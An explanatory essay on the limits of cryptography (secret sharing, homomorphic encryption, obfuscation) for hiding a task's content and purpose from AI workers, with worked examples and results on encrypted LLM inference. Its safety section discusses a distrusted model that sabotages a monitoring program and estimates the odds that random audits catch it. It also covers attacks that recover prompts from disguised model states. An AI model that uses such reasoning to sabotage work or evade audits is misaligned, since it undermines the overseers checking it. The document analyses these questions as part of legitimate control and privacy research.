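# Why secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption do not carry over to AI subtasks that require understanding

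## What is to be hidden from an AI worker, and why?

Since the 1970s cryptographers have worked on ways to let a computer process data that the computer's owner cannot read. Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the key holder can open. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their joint data while each learns nothing beyond that result. People who build systems out of AI models have a similar-sounding goal. They want a model to do one piece of a larger job without finding out what the larger job is. But when that piece is a semantic task, meaning one whose answer depends on what the input means, such as summarising a letter or judging an argument, the cryptographic methods do not keep the input from the model doing the work, and only weaker kinds of secrecy are possible.

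### Dividing a task among workers who see little of it

Factored cognition is the research organisation Ought's name for solving a hard problem by combining many small contributions from people or models who know almost nothing about the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and fifteen minutes can answer many questions, but probably not one about an unfamiliar branch of physics. Suppose that person has 100 assistants, who are fast copies of the same person with fifteen minutes each, and every assistant can call on 100 more. The first two levels alone contain 10,100 assistants, none of whom has more than fifteen minutes to understand the problem. Which problems such a tree of assistants could solve is an open question.

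Each person or model in the tree is a worker that does one subtask and sees only what it receives for that subtask. Ought restricted what workers see because it needed records of people thinking in explicit steps within narrow contexts to train machine learning systems on deliberation, not because it wanted to keep secrets from the workers. This training was meant to be part of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's plan for building capable systems by repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has copies of the current model as helpers.

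Ought (2020) tried a small version with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

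Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and cut-offs that the researchers chose afterwards to keep false acceptances rare, the procedure accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Other cut-offs brought overall accuracy down to 55%, so the method worked to some extent but not robustly. Some errors arose because the judges could not see the whole review. For example, one false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The judges saw quotations that described the characters as "kids" and "brats", but it was clear from the full review that they were immature adults.

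Dividing work in this way is now common in software. Anthropic's documentation for its programming assistant, Claude Code, describes subagents, which are separate runs of a model that take over side tasks. An ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context and does not see the user's conversation. It works from the main model's summary of the task and can start subagents of its own, by default down to three layers. The stated benefits include saving context, restricting tools and controlling cost, but not secrecy. The design does not provide secrecy either, since most subagents also load the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of its code.

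The instructions for splitting a problem can work against secrecy. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) prompts the model that does the splitting to put all the necessary data and instructions into the description of each part, because workers will see neither the original problem nor the other parts. This is sensible if the aim is a correct answer, but a manager that follows it will tend to add a sentence of background to be safe, and that sentence is the one most likely to reveal the purpose.

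*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes giving each tool call only the data it requires, much as an operating system gives each program its own memory. In the agents it examined, successive tools shared one context, with no deliberate policy of isolation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the minimum capabilities its current task needs. But restricting an agent's permissions does not limit what it can infer from the text it receives. Even a model with no tools may guess from the wording of a request why somebody sent it.

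### The safety reason

The safety argument for keeping an AI worker ignorant is that if it cannot tell what its work is for, it cannot steer the overall project towards an aim of its own.

A laboratory may suspect that its best model has aims the laboratory does not share, but still want the model's help writing a program to screen other models' output for attempts to manipulate readers. If the model knows what the program is for, it can leave a weakness in the one function where that would matter. If it is asked only for a function that splits text into sentences, it has no particular reason to treat the request differently from thousands of others.

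A model that cannot tell which subtask is crucial might still sabotage work at random, but it would have to spoil many subtasks to have much chance of hitting the crucial one, and that makes it more likely to be caught. Suppose the laboratory sends out 10,000 subtasks, one of them crucial, and examines a random 2% closely enough to catch any sabotage. A model that recognises the crucial subtask and spoils only that one escapes notice 98% of the time. A model that does not recognise it, and spoils one subtask in twenty, has a 5% chance of hitting the crucial one. The chance that the checks miss all 500 spoiled answers is 0.98^500, or about one in 24,000. These numbers are only illustrative, and a close check may not catch all sabotage in practice.

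*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of this argument, after an experiment that divided the Towers of Hanoi into single moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, a little over a million. A model that errs on 1% of its steps should fail after about a hundred. The researchers gave each move to a separate agent and kept drawing answers until one led all the others by a fixed number of votes. The system completed the task without an error. The paper suggests that if real problems could be divided as finely, one could strictly limit each model's view of the world and its influence on it. Auditing would become easier, and agents working independently would be less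 able to collude.

The paper argued for this benefit but did not test it. Its experiment could hardly have done so, because the prompt opened with the rules of the puzzle. Each agent saw only one step of the work but could know exactly what it was helping to solve. All the agents also ran on the same underlying model, so voting could remove one copy's accidental error but not a disposition that all the copies shared.

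Hiding a task's purpose from an AI worker, even completely, does not prevent all harm, because some harmful aims do not depend on knowing the purpose. A model that aimed to make software in general easy to break into could weaken every security function it wrote, and a model that favoured one company could slant its answers wherever that company's name appeared. Hiding the purpose also keeps a well-meaning model from recognising a crime and refusing to help with it. People who misuse AI models already split their requests so that no single piece triggers a refusal, and the laboratory that hides its screening program from a suspect model is using the same method.

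Optimists and sceptics about hiding a subtask's purpose disagree mostly about capability. A model has to be quite capable before its sabotage would get past a competent reviewer, and a model that capable may also be good at guessing what a subtask belongs to. If the crucial parts of safety work are recognisable however they are worded, hiding the purpose protects only the routine parts. That would still be useful, since much of any large project is routine.

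### The privacy reason

Apart from any concern about the aims of models, a client may also prefer that its provider not know its plans.

Suppose a firm is secretly considering a takeover of another company. It needs to know the target's pension liabilities, meaning the retirement benefits owed to current and former employees, because a buyer may have to cover any shortfall. The target describes these liabilities in a long note to its published accounts, and the firm asks an AI worker to summarise the note.

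The firm wants to hide its interest in the target, since a rumour of a bid can raise the target's share price and bring in rivals. The note itself is not confidential, and a plainly worded request to summarise it does not reveal the firm's interest, because an auditor, a student or a journalist writing about underfunded pensions could send the same request. If the firm adds that it is a possible buyer, it reveals its interest, even though the text to be summarised is the same.

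A subtask's content is the information in its text or data, and its purpose is the larger task it serves. A worker writing a summary needs the content but may well be able to do without the purpose, although a summary for a buyer would ideally stress different things than one for a student.

The worker's answer is another secret, and sometimes the most valuable one. A rival may learn more from a two-line summary concluding that the fund is far short of what it owes than from the twenty-page published note. The firm cannot hide the summary from the worker that writes it, but it has good reason to hide it from everyone else.

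### From whom?

It also matters whether data is hidden from the host, who owns or runs the machine, or from the worker, the model that runs on it. In everyday speech people conflate the two, saying they "told the AI" something when they mean that a company now has a copy of it. But if a firm runs a model on its own machines, the worker reads the pension note and no outside host does. Homomorphic encryption separates the two in another way, by letting a host process data that it cannot read.

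Several workers may also pool what they saw. Cryptographers would call this collusion even without a conspiracy, because one observer who sees all the requests is enough. Suppose the firm sends one worker the pension note, sends a second the target's loan agreements and asks what happens if the company changes hands, and asks a third about merger control. The pension request alone could be for an essay or an audit, but the three requests together make a takeover the obvious guess. If all three workers run at the same provider, that provider can combine the requests even if the workers never communicate.

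| What the firm might hide | From the host | From the worker | From workers that pool what they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: the text of the pension note | The host can read it unless it arrives encrypted | The worker reads it in order to summarise it | Together they have every document the firm sent out |
| Purpose: the takeover | The host can guess from the request and from the customer's account | The worker can guess from the request and any background in it | They can guess from all the requests at once |
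| Answer: the finished summary | The host can read it unless it leaves encrypted | The worker wrote it | Together they have every partial answer |

The safety reason and the privacy reason call for hiding information from different parties. A laboratory that distrusts its own model is itself the host, and wants to hide the task's purpose from the worker. The firm with the takeover plan mainly wants to hide the plan from the host and from anyone who might later obtain the host's records. A method can therefore work for one and be useless to the other.

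### Why cryptography looks like the remedy

The cryptographer Craig Gentry built the first encryption scheme that allows arbitrary computation on encrypted data. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) explains how to delegate the processing of data without giving away access to it, and calls the party that does the processing a "worker". One of its examples is a search through files stored with a cloud company. The company never sees the files unencrypted, and the client can also encrypt the description of the search so that the company does not learn what the client is looking for. On a quick reading, this covers everything in the table, since the firm would send an encrypted note with an encrypted instruction and get back an encrypted summary.

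Gentry explains homomorphic encryption with a story about Alice, a jeweller who distrusts her workers. She locks gold and diamonds in a transparent box with gloves built into its walls, so the workers can assemble a ring but cannot take anything out. Gentry counts the transparency among the flaws of the analogy, because Alice's workers can easily tell what they are handling, whereas a host that processes encrypted data cannot. The transparent box is a more accurate picture of an AI worker that has to understand its material, because that worker also has to see what it is handling.

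A machine can compute on encrypted data without interpreting it, because it follows the same steps whatever the data contains. But an AI worker has to understand a pension note to summarise it, so a method that hid the note's meaning would also prevent the worker from writing the summary.

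## How do computers process data they cannot read?

Computers can calculate with data they cannot read because numbers can be disguised in ways that still allow addition and multiplication. In secure multiparty computation, the owner of a number splits it into random pieces and gives each piece to a different party. In homomorphic encryption, the owner encrypts the number and sends it to a single host. Either way, the computers do ordinary arithmetic on numbers they cannot interpret, and the result is also split or encrypted.

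### Splitting a number into shares

Suppose two hospitals want to know how many patients with a rare illness they have in total, but neither wants to disclose its own number. The first has 42 and the second has 30. They enlist three parties, each with its own computer, and do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. So 100 + 3 is 2, and 5 − 10 is 96.

The first hospital picks two random numbers between 0 and 100, say 17 and 88, and calculates the third number that brings the total to 42 modulo 101. That number is 38, because 17 + 88 + 38 = 143, and 143 − 101 = 42. The hospital sends one number to each party. Cryptographers call the three numbers shares and the method additive secret sharing. The second hospital splits 30 in the same way into 55, 60 and 16, which add up to 131, or 30 modulo 101.

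Each party now adds its own two shares. The first gets 17 + 55 = 72, the second gets 88 + 60 = 148, which is 47 modulo 101, and the third gets 38 + 16 = 54. Once they publish these results, anyone can add them to get 173, which is 72 modulo 101, the sum of 42 and 30. The first party's share of the total also happens to be 72, but that party could not have known that the two matched, because its share was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100.

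Two parties that compare their shares still learn nothing about a hospital's number. The first two parties hold 17 and 88, which add up to 4 modulo 101, so the first hospital's number must be 4 plus whatever the third party holds, modulo 101. If the third share is 38, the number is 42; if it is 39, the number is 43; and so on through all 101 possibilities. The two parties have no reason to favour any of these, because the hospital would have dealt 17 and 88 with the same probability, 1 in 10,201, whatever its number was. The same is true of the other pairs. *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based Secure Multiparty Computation* (Escudero, 2022) explains that when a number is split this way among n parties, any n − 1 of the shares are uniformly random. More computing power does not help, because those shares contain no information about the number.

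### Multiplying shared numbers

Multiplication is harder. If x and y are each split into three shares, their product is (x1 + x2 + x3)(y1 + y2 + y3). This expands to nine terms, six of which combine shares that different parties hold.

Beaver (1992), in *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization*, solved this by doing random multiplications in advance and correcting them later. In the version now in common use, the parties start with shares of three numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random, c = a × b, and no party knows any of the three. This is a multiplication triple. To multiply x and y, the parties take three steps:

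1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y.
2. The parties publish the results and add them up, which tells everyone d = x − a and e = y − b.
3. Each party multiplies d by its share of b, multiplies e by its share of a, and adds both to its share of c. One party also adds d × e.

The parties then hold shares of the product, because xy = (a + d)(b + e) = ab + db + ea + de. To multiply 42 by 30 with a = 10, b = 7 and c = 70, the parties publish d = 32 and e = 23. The four terms are 70, 224, 230 and 736, which add up to 1,260, or 48 modulo 101. Real systems use a much larger modulus so the answer does not wrap round. The table gives the shares behind both calculations.

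| Number | First party's share | Second party's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 42 | 17 | 88 | 38 |
| y = 30 | 55 | 60 | 16 |
| x + y = 72 | 72 | 47 | 54 |
| a = 10 | 35 | 61 | 15 |
| b = 7 | 90 | 4 | 14 |
| c = 70 | 22 | 83 | 66 |
| xy = 48 | 100 | 99 | 51 |

Publishing 32 and 23 does no harm because a is random, so 42 − a is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and so is x − a for every other x. Beaver compared a stock of prepared multiplications to a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and hides it perfectly if used only once. Each triple also works only once. If the parties used the same a to hide two numbers, the difference between the published results would be the difference between the numbers. Instance hiding, which obtains a solver's help without showing it the real problem, also works by asking about a randomised problem and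 then correcting the answer.

The parties can make the triples themselves, before anyone has supplied data. Each picks its own shares of a and b at random, so nobody knows the totals. To get shares of c they must multiply, and Escudero describes how two parties can do this with an encryption scheme that permits addition. The first party encrypts its number and sends it to the second. The second multiplies the ciphertext by its own number, subtracts an encrypted random number and sends back the result, which the first decrypts. The decrypted number and the random number add up to the product, and each party knows only one of them.

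This preparation takes a lot of work, but it happens before the data arrives, when nobody is waiting for an answer. After that, each layer of multiplications takes a single round of messages. If sharing the inputs takes S rounds, a full secret multiplication takes M, and the calculation is D layers deep, Beaver's method reduces the total from S + DM + 1 rounds to S + M + D. For a calculation 100 layers deep, with S = 1 and M = 10, the total falls from 1,002 rounds to 111.

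Addition and multiplication can also express logic. If x and y are bits, "x and y" is xy, "not x" is 1 − x, and "x or y" is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). A programmer can therefore turn any computation of bounded length into a circuit, which is a fixed diagram of these operations, called gates, where the outputs of some gates are the inputs to others.

Garbled circuits, a two-party method from the computer scientist Andrew Yao's work in the 1980s, hide data by replacing the 0 and the 1 on every wire of a circuit with random labels, rather than by splitting the data into shares. One party prepares an encrypted table for each gate, in which the two input labels decrypt only the correct output label. The other party uses the tables to work through the circuit gate by gate, without learning which labels stand for 0 and which for 1.

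### Calculating with ciphertexts

Homomorphic encryption needs only one host. The client generates the keys and encrypts the data. The host then evaluates a function on the ciphertexts without the secret key and returns an encrypted result, which the client decrypts. Decrypting this result must take no more work than decrypting a fresh ciphertext, however long the calculation was. Otherwise, the host could return the original ciphertexts with a description of the function, and the client would have to decrypt the data and compute the function itself.

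Gentry and three colleagues devised a scheme that uses nothing more advanced than whole numbers. It encrypts one bit at a time, and with unrealistically small numbers it works like this:

- **Key generation.** The client picks a secret odd number p, say 1,501.
- **Encryption.** The client picks a small random number, odd to encrypt a 1 and even to encrypt a 0, and adds it to a random multiple of p. A 1 might become 5 + 37 × 1,501 = 55,542, and a 0 might become 4 + 52 × 1,501 = 78,056.
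- **Evaluation.** The host adds or multiplies the ciphertexts. The sum is 133,598 and the product is 4,335,386,352.
- **Decryption.** The client divides by p and checks whether the remainder is odd or even. The sum leaves 9, which is odd, so 1 + 0 = 1. The product leaves 20, which is even, so 1 × 0 = 0.

Addition here is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 gives 0. Encrypting in this version requires the secret key, but the client can let others encrypt by publishing a list of encryptions of zero. Anyone can then add a random selection from the list to the bit they want to hide.

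The small random number is called noise, and the scheme would be insecure without it. Ciphertexts with no noise would be exact multiples of p, and anyone with two or more could recover p using Euclid's algorithm for finding common divisors. Noise makes them only near-multiples, and nobody knows an efficient way to find p from those if the numbers are large enough. If the noise has 100 bits, the scheme's suggested sizes give p 10,000 bits and turn a single bit of data into a ciphertext of about ten billion bits. Later schemes are far more compact.

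Noise also limits how long the host can calculate. The noise in two ciphertexts is added when the host adds them and multiplied when it multiplies them. In the example, the product had noise of 20. If the host multiplies that ciphertext by itself, the noise becomes 400, and multiplying the result by the encryption of 1 raises it to 2,000. That is more than p, so the remainder is 499. The client reads this odd number as 1, although the correct answer to 0 × 0 × 1 is 0.

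The client could remove the noise by decrypting the data and encrypting it again, but then it would be doing part of the host's work. In Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, the host runs the decryption procedure while everything stays encrypted. The client supplies an encrypted copy of the secret key. Because decryption can be written as a circuit, the host can evaluate it on the encrypted key and the noisy ciphertext, which produces a new encryption of the same bit. Running the circuit adds some noise to the new ciphertext, but the old noise is gone. If there is room for at least one more addition or multiplication before the next refresh, the host can continue computing indefinitely.

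The simple scheme above cannot quite do this, because dividing by p is too complicated for it. The solution is to publish a disguised hint about p that lets the host do part of the division beforehand. The hint makes bootstrapping possible, but the scheme's security then also depends on the assumption that nobody can efficiently work out p from the hint.

### What the methods guarantee

Two of the three shares have perfect secrecy, which means that the probability of an observer seeing any particular pair of values is the same whatever the secret is. Statistical security is a somewhat weaker guarantee. It allows these probabilities to differ by a tiny amount, typically about one in a trillion, but still holds against an observer with unlimited computing power.

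Homomorphic encryption with a public key cannot offer either, since an observer with unlimited time could try every possible key. It offers semantic security, which cryptographers define with a game. An adversary chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one and guesses which it is. A blind guess is right half the time. The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary can beat that rate by more than a negligible amount, one that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as the key length k grows.

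A public-key scheme that always encrypted the same message in the same way would be insecure, because an adversary could encrypt candidate messages with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext. Encryption therefore has to be randomized, so a host cannot even tell whether two ciphertexts contain the same message.

Semantic security means that a ciphertext does not help an efficient observer work out anything about the message except its length. A host without the key cannot tell an encrypted pension note from an encrypted string of random letters of the same length. The term is unrelated to semantic tasks such as summarising.

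In multiparty computation, the parties exchange many messages, and they might learn something from the combination even if each message is secure on its own. Cryptographers therefore compare the protocol with an imaginary trusted person who collects everyone's inputs, computes the result and announces only that. The protocol is secure if a program called a simulator, given only the colluding parties' inputs and outputs, can produce a fake version of everything those parties see that nobody can tell from the real one. The colluding parties can then learn nothing from the real messages that they couldn't have learned from the fake ones, which were made without access to the other parties' inputs.

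Suppose the first two parties collude while adding up the hospitals' patients. They see the shares 17, 88, 55 and 60, the third party's published result of 54, and the total of 72. A simulator given only the total can pick four random numbers as the shares. If it happens to pick the same four, the two parties' results are 72 and 47, and the third must be 54 to bring the total to 72. It does this without using the hospitals' own counts, 42 and 30. For a multiplication, it can also pick the published d and e at random, since the real ones are random too.

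The guarantee covers the process of computing but not what the result reveals. In *Secure Multiparty Computation (MPC)*, Lindell (2020) gives the example of two people who securely compute their average salary. Each can then work out exactly what the other earns. Likewise, the first hospital can subtract its own 42 patients from the total of 72. The method also does not stop anyone from entering a false number, since the imaginary trusted person would have accepted it too.

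### How many parties may collude

Additive sharing keeps a number secret as long as at least one party keeps its share private. If all the parties pool their shares, they can add them up to recover the number. Splitting a number among three parties therefore doesn't protect it from a provider whose machines run all three.

For whole computations, the limit depends on whether the colluding parties only pool the information they receive or also deviate from the protocol. Escudero sets out which kinds of security are possible for arbitrary functions. "Computational" in the table means security only against observers with limited computing power, as in semantic security.

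| Colluding parties | If they follow the protocol | If they also cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | Perfect | Perfect |
| Fewer than half | Perfect | Statistical, if everyone can broadcast to all the others |
| Up to all but one | Computational | Computational, but they can keep the others from getting the result |

With three parties, "fewer than half" means one. Protocols for this case usually use a method by the cryptographer Adi Shamir instead of additive shares. The owner draws a random straight line whose height at zero is the secret and gives each party one point on it. One point reveals nothing about the secret, but any two determine the line, so the computation can continue if one party drops out. To protect against larger groups that pool their points, the owner uses a more complicated curve.

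The worked example keeps both addition and multiplication perfectly secret from two of the three parties, which the table seems to rule out, because it assumes that the triples already exist. If the parties make the triples with encryption, the whole computation is only computationally secure. If an outside dealer supplies them, the dealer must not collude with anyone, because it knows that a is 10 and can work out from the published 32 that x is 42.

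Cheating can reveal secrets as well as spoil results. In an example from Escudero, three parties compute the product of their inputs, and one of the first two enters 0. The answer should then be 0, which tells that party nothing about the other inputs. But if the party can secretly add 1 to the product of the first two inputs, that product becomes 1 and the final answer is the third party's input. To prevent this, protocols for a cheating majority attach a check value to each shared number x, equal to x multiplied by a secret random number. A party that alters x must also alter the check value to match, without knowing the secret number. Modulo 101, a guess would succeed on average once in 101 attempts, which is another reason to use a larger modulus.

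With homomorphic encryption, any number of hosts can compare ciphertexts without learning anything about the data, but if one of them obtains the secret key, they can read all of it.

### What both methods require

Someone has to write the function as a circuit before the computation starts, and the machines then carry out every gate in the same way whatever the data is. An ordinary program can choose its next step based on a value, but on hidden data that would reveal something about the value. Suppose a program should use formula A for patients over 65 and formula B for everyone else. To keep the choice hidden, the machines compute both formulas and combine the results as tA + (1 − t)B, where t is a hidden bit that is 1 if the patient is over 65 and 0 otherwise.

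A search has to touch every record for the same reason. On an ordinary computer, finding a name in a sorted list of a million takes about 20 look-ups, because each one rules out half of what remains. A host that skipped half of an encrypted list would learn that the name was not in that half. The client also has to fix the size of the answer in advance, and the host fills any unused space with zeros. A client can speed up the search by giving up some secrecy. For example, revealing that the files it wants are in a particular 1% of its data can reduce the host's work by a factor of 100.

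None of this matters much when people know beforehand what they want to calculate. In 2017 the Boston Women's Workforce Council used multiparty computation to compile pay statistics covering 166,705 employees of 114 companies, which were unwilling to hand over their raw data. The council found a wider gap between men's and women's pay than official figures had suggested. The computers only had to add. People used their judgement to decide what to count as pay, which averages to take and what the results meant, and they didn't need to see any company's figures to do so.

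Nobody can write a short formula for summarising a pension note. The only circuits known to do it well are language models, which are long, fixed sequences of arithmetic operations.

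## When a language model runs under encryption, who is kept in the dark?

Encryption keeps the host in the dark, but not the model. This follows from correctness, which a homomorphic encryption scheme needs as much as it needs secrecy. A scheme is correct if decrypting the result of an encrypted computation gives what the same computation would have produced on unencrypted data. For a language model M and a text x, this means:

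Decrypt(Evaluate(M, Encrypt(x))) = M(x)

The right-hand side is the model's output on the unencrypted text. Real systems only approximate it because they have to simplify some of the model's arithmetic.

Suppose the firm planning a takeover sends the encrypted pension note to a provider whose model plays down bad news about one particular company, and the note is about that company. The provider sees only ciphertext and cannot find the company's name. But the model would give a flattering summary of the unencrypted note, so a correct scheme must return that flattering summary in encrypted form. Similarly, a model that does poor work whenever it recognises safety research will also do poor work on encrypted safety research. The model cannot detect the encryption, because it computes the same function of the same input, apart from small approximation errors.

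Whether an encrypted run involves any understanding makes no difference to secrecy, because the summary and any sabotage still depend on the note in the same way. It is a fair philosophical question, since one could argue that nobody reads the note when the numbers that represent its meaning inside the model never exist in readable form.

A laboratory that distrusts its own model would be worse off running it under encryption. Because the laboratory is the host, encryption would hide the model's work from the laboratory's own monitoring without changing how the model behaves.

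### Secret sharing and sealed hardware

The same holds if several hosts run the model on secret shares. Each host sees random-looking numbers, but the shares of the output add up to M(x), again with small rounding errors.

A trusted execution environment is hardware that protects a computation from the machine's owner. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes its three main properties. Outside software, including the operating system, cannot read or change what runs inside. The processor encrypts the program's memory. The hardware can also prove to a distant client which program it is running, a process called remote attestation, by signing a digital fingerprint of the code together with a fresh random number from the client.

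With sealed hardware, the model clearly reads the text. The client sends the pension note over an encrypted channel, the hardware decrypts it, and the model processes the plain text inside. Attestation can assure the firm that the provider is running the agreed model and not an altered copy, but it does not show whether the agreed model tends to behave badly.

Sealed hardware is also fast. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which it slows a model down by less than 7%. For Puma and BumbleBee, two cryptographic systems that split the work between parties, they give about five and eight minutes per token (a word or part of a word), both with a model of seven billion parameters. But sealed hardware requires the client to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from it through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation, such as its timing.

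### Running a model on ciphertexts

A language model mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, which suits homomorphic encryption. The rest of its work involves exponentials, divisions and square roots. The usual encryption scheme for this purpose, CKKS, works on approximate decimal numbers and can only add and multiply, so engineers replace these functions with polynomials that approximate them over the expected range of inputs.

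*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes THEMIS, a system of this kind for a Meta model with eight billion parameters. The client turns its prompt into numbers and encrypts them. The server holds the model's weights unencrypted but has only ciphertexts of everything that depends on the prompt.

The polynomials made the model's predictions only slightly worse. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In a test without encryption on eight short samples, it rose from 12.67 for the exact model to 12.79 with the polynomials. When the researchers ran one 128-token prompt under encryption three times, they got the expected next token each time.

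THEMIS stops after one pass through the model, which gives scores for the next token. To write a whole summary, the model has to choose a token, add it to the text and run again. In most earlier systems, the client had to decrypt the scores, choose the token and send it back encrypted.

In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) moved this loop to the server with a system called AR-HE. The server computes an encrypted list that has a 1 for the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary and a 0 for every other token. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the list might be (0, 0, 1, 0). The server multiplies each token's numerical representation by its entry in the list and adds up the results, which leaves only the third token's representation. The server does all four multiplications and cannot see which entry is 1, so it adds a token to the text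 without learning which one.

Kanpak and Unat also compared the encrypted output with the same model's unencrypted output. They ran a very small model on prompts of every length from 40 to 52 tokens, generating two tokens each time. The outputs matched at every length except 48, where the first token differed. Such a mismatch can occur when the two highest-scoring tokens have nearly equal scores and a small approximation error reverses their order. The model's weights were random, so its output was meaningless, but the comparison still shows that encryption hardly changed what the model computed.

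### What it costs

The table gives times on a single Nvidia H100, a processor widely used in AI data centres. Fan and colleagues adapted an earlier system, THOR, to the same model for comparison.

| System | Model | Prompt | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR's method | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 1,651.9 seconds for one pass |
| THEMIS | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 366.4 seconds for one pass |
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small | 32 tokens | 4,630 seconds for the prompt, then 544 seconds per token |

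THEMIS is faster mainly because it prepares the model's weights for use with ciphertexts once and reuses them, whereas THOR's method prepared them repeatedly. AR-HE spends most of its time on bootstrapping. In CKKS, a ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row, and bootstrapping restores that allowance when it runs out. Each bootstrap takes about 0.37 seconds, and an unoptimised version of the system needed 11,751 of them per token, or 4,715 seconds in all. Kanpak and Unat reduced this to 1,072 by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens and skipping work that could not affect the output.

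Even so, a 20-token sentence would take more than four hours, and GPT-2 small dates from 2019. With stored results, one H100 also has only enough memory for fewer than a hundred tokens of prompt and answer together, while a twenty-page pension note would run to many thousands. For Llama-3-8B, Kanpak and Unat project at least 26 minutes per token.

Encrypting only part of the input takes less computation. Fan and colleagues cite a system that encrypted only the last 128 of 4,096 tokens and processed the whole input in 85 seconds on eight consumer graphics cards, with a slightly smaller model. The takeover firm could likewise send the published note unencrypted and encrypt only its question. But the host would then see which company's pensions the firm was asking about.

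This overhead is shrinking quickly, and a future system might run encrypted models almost as fast as ordinary ones. That would be very useful to the firm, which could then hide both the note and its question from the provider. The model would still use the information in the note, because the correctness equation requires the decrypted answer to equal M(x) at any speed. If encryption stopped a company's name from affecting the summary, the decrypted answer would differ from M(x), and the scheme would be faulty. A worker also cannot do a task that requires understanding a text if the text is unintelligible to it.

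### Cheaper disguises

Because encryption is so slow, some researchers disguise a model's numbers instead, by shuffling them or transforming them in secret ways.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AloePri, a system built at ByteDance and Nanjing University. The client creates a secret code that replaces every token in the vocabulary with another, so "pension" might become "violin". The client then rearranges the model's weights to match, disguises them further with noise and secret matrix multiplications, and gives the altered model to the server. From then on, the client sends coded prompts and decodes the replies.

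The prompt is gibberish to the server but not to the model, because the altered weights treat "violin" as the original weights treated "pension". Lin and colleagues formalize this requirement as the commutation condition, which says that running the altered model on the disguised input must give, within a small error, the disguised version of the original model's output. This is the correctness equation with a disguise in place of encryption.

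AloePri ran a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters about as fast as normal, with an accuracy loss of at most 3.5%. The attacks that Lin and colleagues tried recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens. These results are impressive for a model more than 80 times the size of the one THEMIS ran, but testing against particular attacks gives much weaker evidence than a proof of semantic security. AloePri always replaces a given token with the same substitute, so a server that watches for long enough can count frequencies, as codebreakers do with simple substitution ciphers. Lin and colleagues consider this attack.

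Simpler schemes that rely on shuffling have a poor record. Shuffling changes the positions of numbers but not their values, so an attacker with a copy of the model may not need to guess the order. They can compute the numbers for candidate texts and look for a match. Designers of these schemes pointed to the enormous number of possible orders. *PermLLM* (2024), for example, calculates that some of its numbers could be in more than 2^117 orders, too many to guess. It also considers the matching attack, but concludes that this would take exponential computing power.

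Recovering a prompt takes much less work if the attacker can test one token at a time, which is possible because the model's internal numbers at each position depend only on the text up to that point. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts almost perfectly from the internal numbers of models whose weights are public, and their attack also worked against several defences based on shuffling or noise. Public weights also weaken shuffling because a host can compare the original weights with the shuffled ones. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) notes that STIP, an earlier shuffling scheme, is not secure when the model is open.

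In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) broke a scheme called KV-Cloak. As a model writes, it caches numbers for each earlier token, and providers often move these caches between machines. KV-Cloak protects each block of the cache by transforming the numbers, adding a marker to one row, shuffling the rows and mixing them. It draws a new shuffle for every block but reuses its other secrets.

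The attackers sent a prompt that repeated a single token. All the rows in a block were then identical, so shuffling them changed nothing except the position of the marker. A block of four rows has 24 possible orders, but here they produced only four distinguishable results. Subtracting one result from another cancelled the repeated data and exposed how the scheme mixed the rows. From this the attackers worked out how to undo the disguise, and they could then undo it on other users' blocks.

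On 3,000 real user prompts, the attack recovered all the tokens in each block but not their order, and a language model then ordered them well enough to recover much of the meaning. In a separate test with invented passwords, card numbers and similar private data, the attack picked the right value out of 100 candidates 97.5% of the time. The attack requires access to the stored caches. Changing the reused secrets between users prevents the attacker from applying what it learned to someone else's data. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the flaw, and Yi and colleagues found the same weakness in PermLLM and one other scheme.

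Some systems also use shuffling to protect a provider's model from its clients. The server sends the client intermediate results to process, shuffled to keep the client from working out the model's weights. Li, Wang and colleagues defeated this defense in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (May 2026) by sending nearly identical inputs. If one input produces the shuffled values 3.10, 0.20 and 1.50, and another produces 1.51, 3.09 and 0.21, the matching values are obvious. After matching enough of them, the attackers could solve equations for the weights. The queries cost about a dollar for each of two small language models.

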